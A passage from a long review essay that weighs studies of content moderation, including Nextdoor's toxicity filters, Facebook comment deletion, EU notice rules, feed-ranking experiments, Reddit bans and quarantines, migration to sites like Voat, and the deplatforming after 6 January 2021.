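Both interpretations depend on how much the filter changed what people saw, which was very little in absolute terms. In the 2023 trial, the average member without the filter saw 0.085 offensive posts in 60 days, or about one for every twelve people. The filter cut that to 0.004, and it cut views of offensive comments from 0.24 to 0.07. Together, these reductions come to a quarter of a view per person over two months. The 2022 filter removed at least as much, because it reduced the average from 2.4 offensive comments to 2.1 in a single month. (The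 comparison is rough, because the trials defined "offensive" differently.)

Grüning and Katsaros argue unconvincingly that the 2023 trial rules out a weak filter as the explanation. Of the 40,000 participants they followed for longer, 93% had seen no offensive content in the month before they enrolled, and 69% had not visited Nextdoor at all. A filter has little chance to change people who would rarely have seen the content it hides.

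If the intervention changed the behavior of the other 7% by 0.2 standard deviations, a modest but real effect, the average effect across the whole sample would be 0.014, below the 0.02 that the trial could reliably detect. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average. Grüning and Katsaros also examined these 2,828 people separately and found no change in their use of the site or their posting. That is better evidence, but with a group this small, the analysis could detect only larger effects.

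The trials also could not show how authors respond when they lose readers, although those authors have the most reason to move to another site. The trials compared people who saw fewer insults with people who saw more. Nextdoor hid an offensive post from readers who had the filter, no matter who wrote it, so authors in both halves of the trial lost about the same share of their audience.

The researchers also had no data from other sites, so they could not tell whether members took their quarrels to a Facebook group. Nextdoor is an unusual place to look for displacement, because members join with their real names and home addresses and talk only to people who live nearby, an audience few other sites could offer them.

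### Deletion with a warning on Facebook

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) comes closer to measuring the effect on authors. It analyzes 412 million Facebook comments that American adults posted in the summer of 2022. Facebook's software scored how likely each comment was to break the company's rule against violence and incitement. If the score was above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. If it was above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment, warned the author, and suspended some repeat offenders for a day.

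The researchers used *regression discontinuity*, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. Suppose Facebook deletes comments scoring above 0.90. Comments scoring 0.89 and 0.91 are nearly alike, but Facebook will usually delete only the second. If the people who wrote them behave differently afterwards, the deletion is probably the reason. The method is almost as good as a randomized trial for comments near the cutoff, but it cannot measure the effect of deleting comments far from the cutoff.

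After Facebook deleted a comment, its author broke the rules less often. Authors also posted less at first, then gradually returned to their usual rate, but they continued to break the rules less often. In threads that had 20 or fewer comments when Facebook intervened, other participants also broke the rules less. There was no significant effect in longer threads. Hiding a comment had only small and statistically insignificant effects on its author and on the thread.

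The study counted a violation only when Facebook hid or deleted a comment. A commenter who learned to word threats so that the software missed them would therefore appear to have stopped breaking the rules, much as a respelled hashtag could escape Instagram's filter. One of the three researchers also worked at Meta, although the finding that hiding did little hardly makes the company look good.

Grüning and Katsaros think the simplest explanation for the difference is that Facebook told people when it deleted their comments but not when it hid them, and people cannot respond to a penalty they do not know about. This is plausible, but deletion also differed from hiding in other ways. It removed the comment for every reader and sometimes led to a suspension, and Facebook used it on comments its software rated as more likely to break the rules.

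Notifying the author also cannot directly explain why other people in short threads behaved better, because Facebook gave them no sign that it had deleted anything. They may never have seen the comment that would have provoked them, or the author may have stopped provoking them after the warning.

Evidence from other cases is mixed on whether notice changes behavior. Grüning and Katsaros cite a large Twitter trial in which a prompt to reconsider an offensive reply led people to send fewer such replies, both at the time and later. But the Facebook groups that publicized their penalties for repeated false posts kept linking to low-credibility sites as often as before. Notice may work better on people who have lost their temper than on people committed to the material. A direct test would be to hide similar comments written by two randomly assigned groups of users and tell only one group, but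 neither the Nextdoor trials nor the Facebook study did this.

### What European law requires platforms to tell authors

The European rule that platforms must state their reasons comes from Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022. It applies to demotion as well as removal, when a platform acts because a post is illegal or breaks its terms. The platform must normally send the author a statement that explains:

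- what the platform did, and for how long if that applies;
- the facts behind the decision, and whether software played a part;
- the law or the term of service that the platform relied on;
- how the author can challenge the decision.

Article 20 gives authors at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform cannot decide complaints by software alone. Article 21 lets authors take the dispute to a certified outside body. Neither Nextdoor trial took place in the European Union.

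These rights address an old objection to secret demotion, that people cannot contest decisions they do not know about. People can see that a post has been removed, but if it stays up and gets little response, they may assume it was dull. Some of these decisions will be wrong, since moderation software can struggle with context and dialect, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note. A platform that secretly demotes posts receives few appeals, so it loses an easy way to find its mistakes. Users who suspect "shadowbanning", the popular name for secret demotion, have no way to check.

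How Article 17 applies to borderline content is less clear. It covers restrictions on posts that are illegal or break the platform's terms, and borderline posts may do neither. A platform could argue that ranking a lurid post low is an ordinary editorial choice, like ranking a boring one low, and needs no explanation. Article 27 requires platforms to describe the main factors in their recommendation systems, but authors would not learn from that description what had happened to a particular post.

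Notice also has drawbacks. It can help people evade a filter by showing them which wording triggered it. The Act makes an exception for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, but not for a persistent harasser. A notice also gives authors a grievance and a reason to try another site, so it could increase migration even as it improves behavior among those who stay. People warned in the Facebook study soon posted about as much as before, which is some reassurance, but the study could not show whether they also began posting threats elsewhere.

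### Hiding more, and measuring time on other sites

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues tested directly for substitution in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (January 2025 version). They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, who installed a browser extension on their computers. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random group of participants, who weren't told when the hiding began. It also measured how long participants spent on 38 related sites where it hid nothing.

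The filter removed 7% of the posts, comments and replies that would have appeared in these people's browsers. They spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (a 9% fall) and 1.8 more minutes a day on the 38 other sites (a 22% rise), with most of the increase on other social media such as Reddit. Some of their activity therefore moved, although they had not chosen the filter and may not have noticed it.

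People may have spent the extra minutes on harmless content, such as Reddit posts about gardening, so the increase is not evidence that harm moved elsewhere or that people went looking for the insults they no longer saw. In a survey experiment with 4,120 other people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, apparently out of curiosity. This suggests a milder explanation for the extra minutes. A feed with fewer toxic posts may hold people's attention less well, and they may then turn to the next site they usually visit.

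Participants with the filter also wrote less toxic posts and comments. The average toxicity of what they wrote fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. This is hard to reconcile with Grüning and Katsaros's view that silent filtering changes what people see but not how they behave. The amount hidden is a better explanation for the difference between this result and Nextdoor's. The extension hid anything scoring above 0.3 on a tool similar to Perspective, while Nextdoor used a cutoff of 0.70 on a site where few posts were offensive to begin with.

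However, the 742 participants were volunteers who use social media heavily on a computer, which is not typical, and they knew they were in a study. The Nextdoor trials are much larger and did not rely on volunteers, so a trial on an ordinary platform with the lower cutoff would provide better evidence than either these trials or the volunteer study.

### A random feed in India

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with an Indian video and image app that has about 200 million users, called "TipTop" in the study to protect its identity. From February 2023, the app gave 2 million randomly chosen users a feed of random posts in their language, while another 6 million kept the normal personalized feed. Kalra analyzed the first month for 231,814 active users who read Hindi. Treated users all got an average feed rather than one that targeted toxic posts, so those who had been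 seeing many toxic posts saw fewer, and those who had been seeing very few saw slightly more.

Users with the random feed viewed 27% fewer toxic posts and shared 20% fewer. They also spent 35% less time on the app, so part of the fall in sharing came from lower use rather than better behavior. In Kalra's direct breakdown of the data, the changed feed accounts for most of the fall, but in the paper's model of user behavior, lower use accounts for about 55% of it. Users were also 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one.

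The experiment had the largest effect on the fifth of users whose feeds had been the most toxic beforehand. Control users in this group saw 38 toxic posts in the month, and the random feed roughly halved that. Those given the random feed also viewed 23% fewer posts of any kind and reported in a survey afterwards that they were spending more time on other apps. Users with less toxic feeds did not report this. The survey reached more than 8,000 people, but it relied on their memory, and its questions covered the time they spent on other apps, not what they saw there. If users in the most toxic group saw about 19 more toxic posts a month on other apps, their total exposure would not have fallen.

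Kalra's explanation for who left resembles the pattern with pirated films and pornography, where people moved most readily if they had a close substitute. Users with the most toxic feeds tended to look at political posts, which they could find on many apps. Those with the least toxic feeds often came for "good morning" greetings to forward on WhatsApp, and rival apps offered few.

This is the best evidence in these trials that committed seekers leave when a feed stops showing them what they want. But it does not show that they would leave if the app demoted only toxic posts. The random feed also took away the songs, jokes and religious posts that the app had learned they liked, which alone could have made many of them leave.

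### Five new rankings on three sites

A ranking can also change which posts come first while still showing people what interests them. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five such rankings on 9,386 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. A browser extension changed participants' feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time, for up to about five months. One ranking, which was close to ordinary demotion, moved insults, threats and moral outrage down the feed and compassionate or well-reasoned posts up. Another only moved the constructive posts up, and the other three added posts or replaced political ones.

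Stray and colleagues' main result is that people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They present these figures as averages over all five rankings, but the figures are almost identical to those they list for the two rankings that moved constructive posts up, so the results for each ranking are a safer guide. The table shows these results as changes in minutes per day, with an asterisk marking statistically significant changes (p < 0.05).

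| Ranking | Facebook | X | Reddit | All three sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts up, toxic posts down | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* | −0.06 |
| Constructive posts up | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.26 |
| Political posts replaced with ones that defy stereotypes | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 | +0.06 |
| Reliable news added | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Political posts replaced with ones both parties would value | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 | −0.30* |

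With the ranking that demoted toxic posts, participants spent less time on Facebook and more on X, but their total time on the three sites hardly changed. They may have moved from Facebook to X, or they may have liked the new X better and the new Facebook less. One of the researchers' checks suggests that they moved. Among participants who had not used X before the experiment, neither Facebook time nor X time changed detectably, so both changes seem to come from people who already used X and could easily spend more time there.

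Participants who moved to X would not have escaped the intervention, because the extension reordered the feed there too. This is an advantage of changing several sites at once, which an individual platform cannot do. But the extension did not record time on phones or on other sites such as TikTok, so some activity may have moved there unrecorded.

The same ranking reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.04 standard deviations, a very small improvement. Unlike adding news or posts that defied stereotypes, it did not significantly worsen people's reported experience of the sites.

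Neither the browser experiments nor the Indian trial can show what creators would do if a platform changed everyone's feed. A browser extension changes only what its own users see, so it cannot change the experience of whole groups together, as Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*. The Indian app changed the feeds of only 1% of its users, so people who made toxic posts kept nearly all their audience and had no new reason to leave. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits from a full rollout, because creators would adapt to the new ranking. Some creators might instead move to a site that still rewarded the old style, and take their followers with them. To find out which happens more, a platform could introduce a new ranking in randomly chosen regions or language communities and track what the most popular creators there post on other sites.

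## Reddit's quarantines and bans, and the sites that took in the users

Reddit consists of forums called subreddits, which users create and volunteer moderators run. When Reddit acts against a subreddit, it affects all the members at once, so they can organize and leave together. The company has used both quarantines, which are mild, and bans, which are severe, sometimes on the same subreddit. Researchers could compare the two because a public archive holds most of Reddit's posts.

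Reddit's milder measure is the *quarantine*, which removes a forum from search results, recommendations and r/all, a page of popular posts from the whole site. Anyone who goes directly to the forum's address must click through a warning. A ban closes the forum and removes its old posts, but members keep their accounts.

### Quarantine kept newcomers out but did not change members

*Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two large forums. Reddit quarantined r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum, in September 2018 and r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, in June 2019. The researchers used an interrupted time series covering the six months before and after each quarantine. They also compared each forum with 100 others where many of its members posted.

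The number of people posting for the first time fell by 79.5% in r/TheRedPill and 58% in r/The_Donald. There was no sign that the publicity attracted curious visitors. The number of newcomers also fell in the comparison forums, by an average of 32% in one set and 41% in the other. Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest that the quarantines depressed activity in neighboring forums, which would be a diffusion of benefits. The counting method could also have produced some of the fall. The researchers counted people as new if they had not posted since the data began, so they would mistake fewer returning members for newcomers as the months passed. If the quarantines caused none of the fall in the comparison forums, they reduced newcomers by about two thirds in r/TheRedPill and about a third in r/The_Donald.

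Existing members posted half as much in r/TheRedPill, but their posting hardly changed in r/The_Donald. They used misogynistic words as often as before in r/TheRedPill, and racist words as often as before in r/The_Donald. Reddit had hoped that the threat of a ban would make members behave better, but by this measure it did not.

The quarantine also gave committed members time to prepare. Moderators of r/The_Donald set up a backup site, thedonald.win, and in November 2019 one of them asked members to bookmark it. The number of newcomers had begun to fall before that request, so an early move to the new site does not explain the decline.

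### What bans did to people who stayed on Reddit

In June 2015 Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, where members ridiculed photographs of overweight people. Later that summer it banned r/CoonTown, a racist forum. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) followed 22,211 people who had posted at least five times in r/fatpeoplehate and 3,347 who had done so in r/CoonTown. It matched each person with a similar user of related forums that stayed open.

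After the ban, 21% of the r/fatpeoplehate group stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of their matched users. For r/CoonTown the difference was smaller, 19% against 16%, but its members were also more likely to delete their accounts. Those who stayed on Reddit posted about as much as their matched users, but their use of words typical of the banned forums fell relative to those users, by 91% in the r/fatpeoplehate group and 81% in the r/CoonTown group.

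Much of that fall was probably automatic, because the earlier figures included posts in the banned forums. If a member used slurs constantly in r/CoonTown and almost never elsewhere, closing the forum would remove nearly all of their slurs from Reddit without changing how they behaved anywhere else.

After the bans, the researchers found 1,201 other subreddits where former r/fatpeoplehate members had at least doubled their posting, and 275 where former r/CoonTown members had. Former r/CoonTown members became more active in r/The_Donald, for example. Hate words did not become significantly more common in these subreddits, among either the arrivals or the existing members. But the word lists came from the banned forums, so they could miss other kinds of abuse.

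A larger ban in June 2020 provides a better test. Reddit closed about 2,000 subreddits under a new rule against hateful content. *The Great Ban* (2024) found that toxicity fell afterward, but Di Lizia and Shevchenko point out in *Can hate speech be banned online?* (2026) that it included comments in the banned forums. They identified 189,000 people who had commented in the larger banned forums earlier in 2020, and compared what these people wrote elsewhere on Reddit with what other users wrote.

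Slurs per comment fell by about 20%. This is far less than 81% or 91%, but it measures a change in behavior in places that stayed open. Most of the drop remained when the researchers compared people within the same discussion, so a move to politer forums or stricter moderators cannot explain most of it. Some of the drop might be due to users respelling slurs.

Former members of the banned forums were no more likely than other users to leave Reddit. The most involved members wrote more comments elsewhere on the site (10% more according to the paper's introduction, 5% according to its results). They replied to one another more often for only about a week, which suggests that they did not rebuild their old groups on Reddit.

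Di Lizia and Shevchenko think that members had been carrying habits from the banned forums into other discussions, and gradually lost them after the bans. Slur use fell over about ten weeks, which is consistent with that explanation. But people who had barely used the banned forums reduced their slurs about as much as people who had spent much of their time there, and if habit were the cause, the heavy users should have changed more. Some people may also have started using their slurs on other sites instead, which the study could not observe.

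### Where r/The_Donald and r/Incels went

In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020), Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues followed two communities to their new sites. In November 2017 Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for "involuntary celibates", men who blame women and their own looks for not having a partner. A core member then created incels.co. In February 2020 Reddit stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting, and many went to thedonald.win. Reddit banned the empty forum four months later.

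The researchers collected posts for 120 days before and after each move. They fitted a trend line to each period, leaving out the 15 days on either side of the move, when activity was erratic. The daily figures below are each community's values on those lines immediately before and after its move. The totals are simple counts over each 120-day period.

| | r/The_Donald | thedonald.win | r/Incels | incels.co |
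|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 26,650 | 12,230 | 4,840 | 2,190 |
| People posting per day | 7,590 | 2,820 | 960 | 180 |
| Newcomers per day | 215 | 137 | 225 | 10 |
| Accounts that posted in 120 days | 80,002 | 38,510 | 18,088 | 2,270 |
| Posts in 120 days | 2.95 million | 2.67 million | 358,000 | 411,000 |

Both communities lost more than half their daily posts when they moved, and an even larger share of the people posting. Incels.co attracted hardly any new users at first. Defenders of reduced visibility would expect this, because a separate site has no equivalent of Reddit's front page or its millions of passing users.

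The bottom row is less encouraging. Over four months, thedonald.win had only 10% fewer posts than r/The_Donald, and incels.co had 15% more than r/Incels, from an eighth as many accounts. (The archive missed some Reddit posts, so the Reddit totals should be somewhat higher.) r/Incels had been growing quickly before the ban, and the estimated fall in posts is measured against that rising trend. The ban may well have prevented further growth, but the community remained very active.

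The average member of each new site posted much more than the average member of the old forum. To find out why, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked for people who used the same name in both places, and found 8,651 in the Trump community and 286 in the incel community. These people had already been unusually active on Reddit. Those from r/The_Donald had averaged 127 posts each in the four months before the move, compared with 37 for all members. After moving, the typical matched person posted about 43% less in the Trump community and 31% less in the incel community. So the averages were higher on the new sites because the people who moved were already more active, not because they posted more after moving.

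The heaviest posters cut back the most, to about a quarter of their earlier rate, while the least active at least doubled theirs. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring because it suggests that the move did not energize a dedicated core. But users chosen for posting unusually often or rarely in one period usually post at a rate closer to average in the next, so some of this pattern would have appeared without any ban.

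The content of posts changed more in the Trump community than in the incel community. The researchers counted posts that mentioned the Trump community's favorite targets, such as Democrats and "leftists", and that Perspective rated as highly toxic. Among matched people who wrote such toxic posts both before and after the move, the toxic share rose by about 32%. These people also said "we" and "they" more often, which can signal a stronger division between insiders and outsiders. Among the incels, toxicity rose by 10%, but that could be due to chance. Angry, obscene and sexual words became slightly more common in both groups.

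The study followed the same people, so selection can't explain the 32% figure, and the figure is evidence of intensification. It doesn't prove that the move was the cause, because the study had no comparison group and the four months after February 2020 included the start of the pandemic and the killing of George Floyd by a police officer. The toxicity result holds if the analysis stops before Floyd's death, but that shorter period still includes the start of the pandemic.

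### The accounting rule applied to r/The_Donald

These figures can go into the rule that harm left equals *m* × *k* + *b*, if toxic posts stand in for harm. Immediately after the move, 2,820 people posted per day where 7,590 had done so before, which makes *m* 0.37. Each person on the new site posted 1.24 times as often as the average member of the old forum. If each post was also 1.32 times as likely to be toxic, *k* is 1.24 × 1.32, or about 1.64. With no spillover,

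harm left = 0.37 × 1.64 + 0 ≈ 0.61

which is a fall of 39%. (Here *k* includes the fact that busy members were more likely to move, because the aim is to estimate the total, not to explain it.) For the total not to fall, the average post would have had to become more than twice as toxic.

The result is different with the 120-day totals. Here *m* is 0.48, because 38,510 accounts replaced 80,002. Each account posted 1.88 times as much as before, so *k* is about 2.48 and the harm left is 1.19, a rise of 19%.

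The two answers differ because posting on thedonald.win grew during the four months, ending at about the old forum's level. Most of that growth followed Floyd's death on 25 May and the protests over it. r/The_Donald would surely have been busier in those weeks too, so comparing them with the calmer winter before makes the move look worse than it was. The 0.61 figure is probably closer to the effect of closing the forum, at least in the early weeks. The 1.19 figure shows that a community on its own site can still grow in response to the news.

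Both calculations rest on assumptions that the study cannot check:

- Nobody moved to a site other than thedonald.win. Anyone who did would raise *m*.
- The new site caused no harm on Reddit or elsewhere, so *b* is zero. In the first calculation, *b* could reach 0.39 before the benefit disappeared.
- People who kept their usernames became more toxic by the same amount as everyone else. They made up only about a fifth of the new site's users.
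- A toxic post does the same harm wherever it appears. One that 50 regulars read may do less harm than one that 50,000 people read, or more if the regulars use it to plan harassment.

r/The_Donald was already in quarantine during the earlier four months, so the calculation measures only the additional effect of closing it. The total effect on newcomers would be larger if measured against a forum that Reddit had never restricted.

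For r/Incels, the same method gives about 0.5 immediately after the ban, but the assumption about other destinations is clearly wrong. Another subreddit for incels, r/Braincels, became popular after the ban and stayed open for almost two years. More than 50,000 people used it during its lifetime, compared with 2,270 accounts on incels.co in that site's first four months. Many of the r/Braincels users had probably never used r/Incels, but a study of incels.co alone must miss much of the displacement.

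### Trouble carried back to Reddit

People who join a replacement site often keep their Reddit accounts, and may bring the new site's habits back to Reddit. In *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025), Russo, Styzcen and colleagues cite earlier work as evidence of this, including their own on people active on both Reddit and a fringe site. Bringing those habits back would make *b* positive in the accounting rule.

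Neither study of the 2015 and 2020 bans found more hate speech from former members on the rest of Reddit. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because both bans affected thousands of people, and the average can improve while a small group that also uses a fringe site gets worse. Neither study could measure that group separately. To estimate *b*, a researcher would need to know both the group's size and how badly its members behave.

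### What the arrivals did to Voat

Users who move can also affect people already on the new site. Voat, a near copy of Reddit with far fewer rules, opened in 2014 and closed in December 2020. So many people arrived after the r/fatpeoplehate ban that Voat's servers crashed.

Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, studied six ordinary Voat forums that had no connection with the banned subreddits. The forums were for funny posts, games, technology, videos, pictures and animated images. Their average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from about 0.12 in late 2015 to more than 0.24 in mid-2018, then leveled off. The matching Reddit forums had no such rise. The difference was largest in the forum for funny posts, while the technology forum was hardly more toxic than Reddit's over the whole period.

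Few newcomers became central members. In a typical month, about 3% of them had as many connections as the best-connected tenth of established users. Newcomers mostly talked to each other, and the older members became a shrinking minority. Tomašević and colleagues call this a "hostile takeover" by numbers. After 2018, newcomers and established users mixed more, but by then many established users had themselves arrived in earlier waves. If this account is right, removing a few prominent troublemakers would not have saved these forums. Limiting how fast new accounts could post might have helped.

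However, the researchers could not trace anyone from Reddit to Voat. They identified newcomers by the date of their first post, so their count includes people who found Voat independently. The largest peak in activity came in July 2015, the month Reddit dismissed a popular employee and moderators closed more than 2,000 subreddits in protest. Some people who went to Voat that summer were probably angry about her dismissal and had never visited r/fatpeoplehate.

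Average toxicity could also have risen without anyone becoming more toxic. The number of established users active in these forums fell from about 800 in 2015 to 200 in 2020. If the milder users left first, the average would rise even if the total amount of abuse did not. Losing a pleasant forum would still harm the people who left, but average toxicity does not measure that harm.

The damage was also small. The six Voat forums had 1.4 million posts and comments in seven years, while their Reddit counterparts had 228 million. Harm to Voat's ordinary users counts toward *b*, but even if toxicity on Voat doubled, the increase would add little to a total that included Reddit.

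The timing of a ban may affect where people go. When Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate in 2015, Voat was small, and the users who moved there spread into its general forums. By the time Reddit banned r/GreatAwakening in 2018, Voat already had forums for the same conspiracy theory, QAnon, and most of the newcomers seem to have stayed in those. Tomašević and colleagues infer that bans do more collateral damage when the receiving site is young. This is a reasonable guess, but it rests on only two communities, which also differed in subject and loyalty.

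### Talk of moving and actual moving

Researchers who cannot match usernames sometimes look for posts about migration instead, such as complaints from "Reddit refugees". *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, 2026) shows that this can be misleading. The Voat community related to r/fatpeoplehate had 180 posts and comments in the 90 days before Reddit banned the subreddit and 46,750 in the 90 days from the ban onward, but the share that discussed moving from Reddit fell from 3.8% to 0.6%.

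As the community grew 260-fold, the number of posts about moving rose from about 7 to about 260. Their share of activity fell because most of the new activity was people doing what they had come to do. The share alone would therefore suggest, wrongly, that migration had faded.

After the QAnon ban, activity on the related Voat forums rose from 3,727 posts and comments to 36,051. The share about moving stayed below 1% and did not clearly change. Keyword searches were poor at finding posts about moving. About 80% of the posts that Ahmed's strictest search flagged were on other subjects, and the search missed 87% of the posts that were about moving. Ahmed therefore relied on a sample that a person had read and labeled.

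An increase in posts does not show how many people moved, since a few hundred enthusiasts can write thousands of comments. The best count for r/fatpeoplehate is still crude. In 2017 Chandrasekharan and colleagues reported that 1,536 of its users, about 7% of the 22,211 regular posters they studied, had an exact match for their username on Voat. They nevertheless concluded that Reddit had made these people "someone else's problem" and had probably not made the internet less hateful.

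Their own figures do not support their pessimistic conclusion. If *m*, the share of users who migrated, were 0.07, each migrant would have had to become about 14 times as harmful to cancel the benefit. The true share was probably higher, because people could choose new names or go to other sites, but it would have to be several times higher for their conclusion to follow. Ahmed also cites Monti and colleagues, who found that only part of r/fatpeoplehate and part of r/GreatAwakening moved. The QAnon followers from r/GreatAwakening were more likely to re-establish their old connections on Voat, so a shared belief may hold a group together better than a shared enjoyment of insulting people.

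### The few who joined a recovery forum

Some people used a ban as a chance to leave the "manosphere" altogether, a group of anti-feminist communities that includes r/TheRedPill and the incel forums. The subreddit r/exredpill is for people who want to give up the manosphere's ideas. Russo and colleagues examined what happened there after Reddit banned r/Braincels in 2019 and r/MGTOW, a forum for men who renounce relationships with women, in 2021. To estimate what r/exredpill would have looked like without each ban, they used its earlier activity and 48 subreddits with a similar audience.

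After Reddit banned r/Braincels, the number of its users who posted for the first time in r/exredpill, a recovery forum, was 95% higher than expected. After the r/MGTOW ban, the number was 23% higher. These increases amounted to 46 and 21 people. More than 50,000 people had used r/Braincels and more than 120,000 had used r/MGTOW, so the bans sent fewer than one user in a thousand to r/exredpill.

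Most of these people seem to have come in good faith. The researchers read 200 comments by newcomers and former manosphere members, and 94% neither attacked the forum nor supported the manosphere. Many described a change of mind.

The quarantines of r/TheRedPill, r/Braincels and r/MGTOW had no reliable effect of this kind. Russo and colleagues suggest that a ban breaks up friendships that a quarantine leaves intact, giving people with doubts a chance to reconsider. They could not test that explanation, and their study doesn't show whether the new arrivals had abandoned their old views a year later.

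The counts exclude people who only read r/exredpill, joined under a new name, or left without joining a support group. The last group may be by far the largest, but people who lose interest and stop posting look the same in Reddit's archive as people who move to a private chat.

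## The bans after 6 January 2021 and the Parler shutdown

Reddit's bans involved one company acting on its own site, whereas in January 2021 several companies acted within days of each other. Their targets included a sitting president, tens of thousands of ordinary accounts and an entire social network. Some of the people affected had already left Reddit a year earlier, when members of r/The_Donald moved to a site of their own.

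On 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol to try to overturn the presidential election. Twitter blocked Trump from posting that day and permanently suspended his account on 8 January (Buntain, Innes and colleagues, 2023, *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming*). Facebook suspended him until at least the inauguration, and YouTube suspended him soon after the attack. Twitter also banned more than 70,000 accounts that it linked to the attack, claims of voter fraud or QAnon. Google and Apple removed Parler, a lightly moderated network popular with Trump's supporters, from their app stores. Amazon then stopped hosting it, and by 11 January it was offline. It returned in February with another host.

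So much happened that week that researchers have struggled to separate the effects of the bans from the effects of the attack itself.

### False links on Twitter

McCabe and colleagues (2024), in a paper in *Nature*, measured how misinformation on Twitter changed after the bans. They counted links to sites known for false stories shared by about 550,000 American users, whom they had matched with voter records to make sure they were real people. Twitter had banned 1,361 of these users, about 0.25%. According to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*, the banned users had shared 24% of the panel's misinformation.

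Sharing of such links fell by about 50% after the bans, according to Northeastern University's *Banning Twitter users reduced misinformation and improved discourse after Jan. 6*. The banned users' own posts cannot account for all of that. If they had supplied 24 of every 100 false links, the other 26 that disappeared must have come from people who kept their accounts, whose sharing would have fallen by about a third. (This is a rough calculation, because the two percentages may not cover the same period.)

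Some of the additional reduction was probably automatic, because about a quarter of the remaining panel members followed at least one banned account and could no longer retweet it. Other heavy sharers left Twitter by choice. The number of panel members sharing QAnon material dropped from about 650 to 200 within two weeks, according to *Study shows banning false information traffickers online can improve public discourse* (2024). For Twitter, this was a diffusion of benefits, but people who leave over a ban are also the most likely to continue elsewhere.

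The bans may not explain all of the fall in sharing of false links. Miller and Hendrix (2024) report in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* that McCabe and colleagues could not reliably estimate the size of the bans' effect, because the attack and the news coverage of it could also have changed what people shared. Joe Biden also took office two weeks after the attack, which left less reason to argue about overturning the election. However, interest does not seem to have been fading before Twitter acted. Sharing of false links had declined immediately after the 2016 election, but after the 2020 election it stayed high until 6 January.

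Between 5 and 13 January, the share of the most popular links that led to unreliable sites fell from 14.8% to 11.5% on Twitter but rose from 10.9% to 11.6% on Facebook, according to ScienceBlog's *Social media bans, restrictions have mixed impact on potential misinformation*. A general loss of interest should have lowered both figures. But the comparison is crude, because Facebook had also suspended Trump and some of the links may have moved there from Twitter.

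### Where Parler's users went

Data from Twitter cannot show whether people who stopped sharing false links there began sharing them on other sites. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, followed the same people across many sites using data from Nielsen, an audience-measurement company that pays people to install tracking software on their computers or phones. The researchers had data on 112,705 of these people and counted their visits to Parler and ten other "fringe" networks, including Gab, Rumble, BitChute and Telegram. Counting visits rather than posts meant that people who only read were included.

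While Parler was offline, more people used fringe networks on a typical day than before the shutdown. The shutdown may not have caused this increase, because the attack had drawn attention to all of these sites and the increase could have come from people who had never used Parler. The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences on a smaller group of 996 people, comparing 344 who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with 652 who had used other fringe sites but had barely used Parler. The table gives the estimated change in the chance that a Parler user visited each kind of site on a given day.

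| | On computers | On phones |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | fell 7.4 percentage points | fell 17.6 points |
| Other fringe sites | rose 10.9 points | rose 15.9 points |
| All fringe sites, including Parler | no significant change | no significant change |

Other fringe sites gained roughly what Parler lost. If each day someone visits a fringe site represents a fixed amount of harm, *m* × *k* in the accounting rule was close to 1, and the shutdown reduced harm by little or nothing while it lasted.

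How close the substitute is probably explains much of this. A person banned from Twitter loses a mass audience that no smaller site can replace. People locked out of Parler lost only one small network out of eleven, and they had already shown by joining it that they would use an alternative to the large platforms. The British block of The Pirate Bay similarly sent users to other torrent sites. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest acting against several fringe platforms at once, much as later British orders blocked dozens of pirate sites.

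However, Twitter's mass ban came in the same week and may have affected the two groups differently. Parler was a gathering place for Trump's supporters, while the comparison group included people who used 4chan or Telegram and may have cared less about losing Trump's tweets. Some of the move to Gab and Rumble may therefore have been a reaction to Twitter's bans. In that case, Parler's closure sent fewer people to other sites than the table suggests, and it may have reduced the use of fringe sites. The two groups followed similar trends in December, but they could still have reacted differently in January.

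Many people use Telegram as an ordinary messaging app, and the study counted a visit to talk to relatives the same as a visit to an extremist channel. With only 344 Parler users, it could also have missed a modest fall in total use.

### Twitter users who tried other sites

Most people on Twitter kept their accounts in January 2021 but could no longer read Trump's tweets. Wei and Yang (2025) studied their reactions in *Deplatforming Donald Trump influences platform migration between Twitter and alternative sites*, using the desktop browsing records of 12,400 American Twitter users from 1 January to 18 February. The researchers left out 6 and 7 January, when the attack had distorted people's habits.

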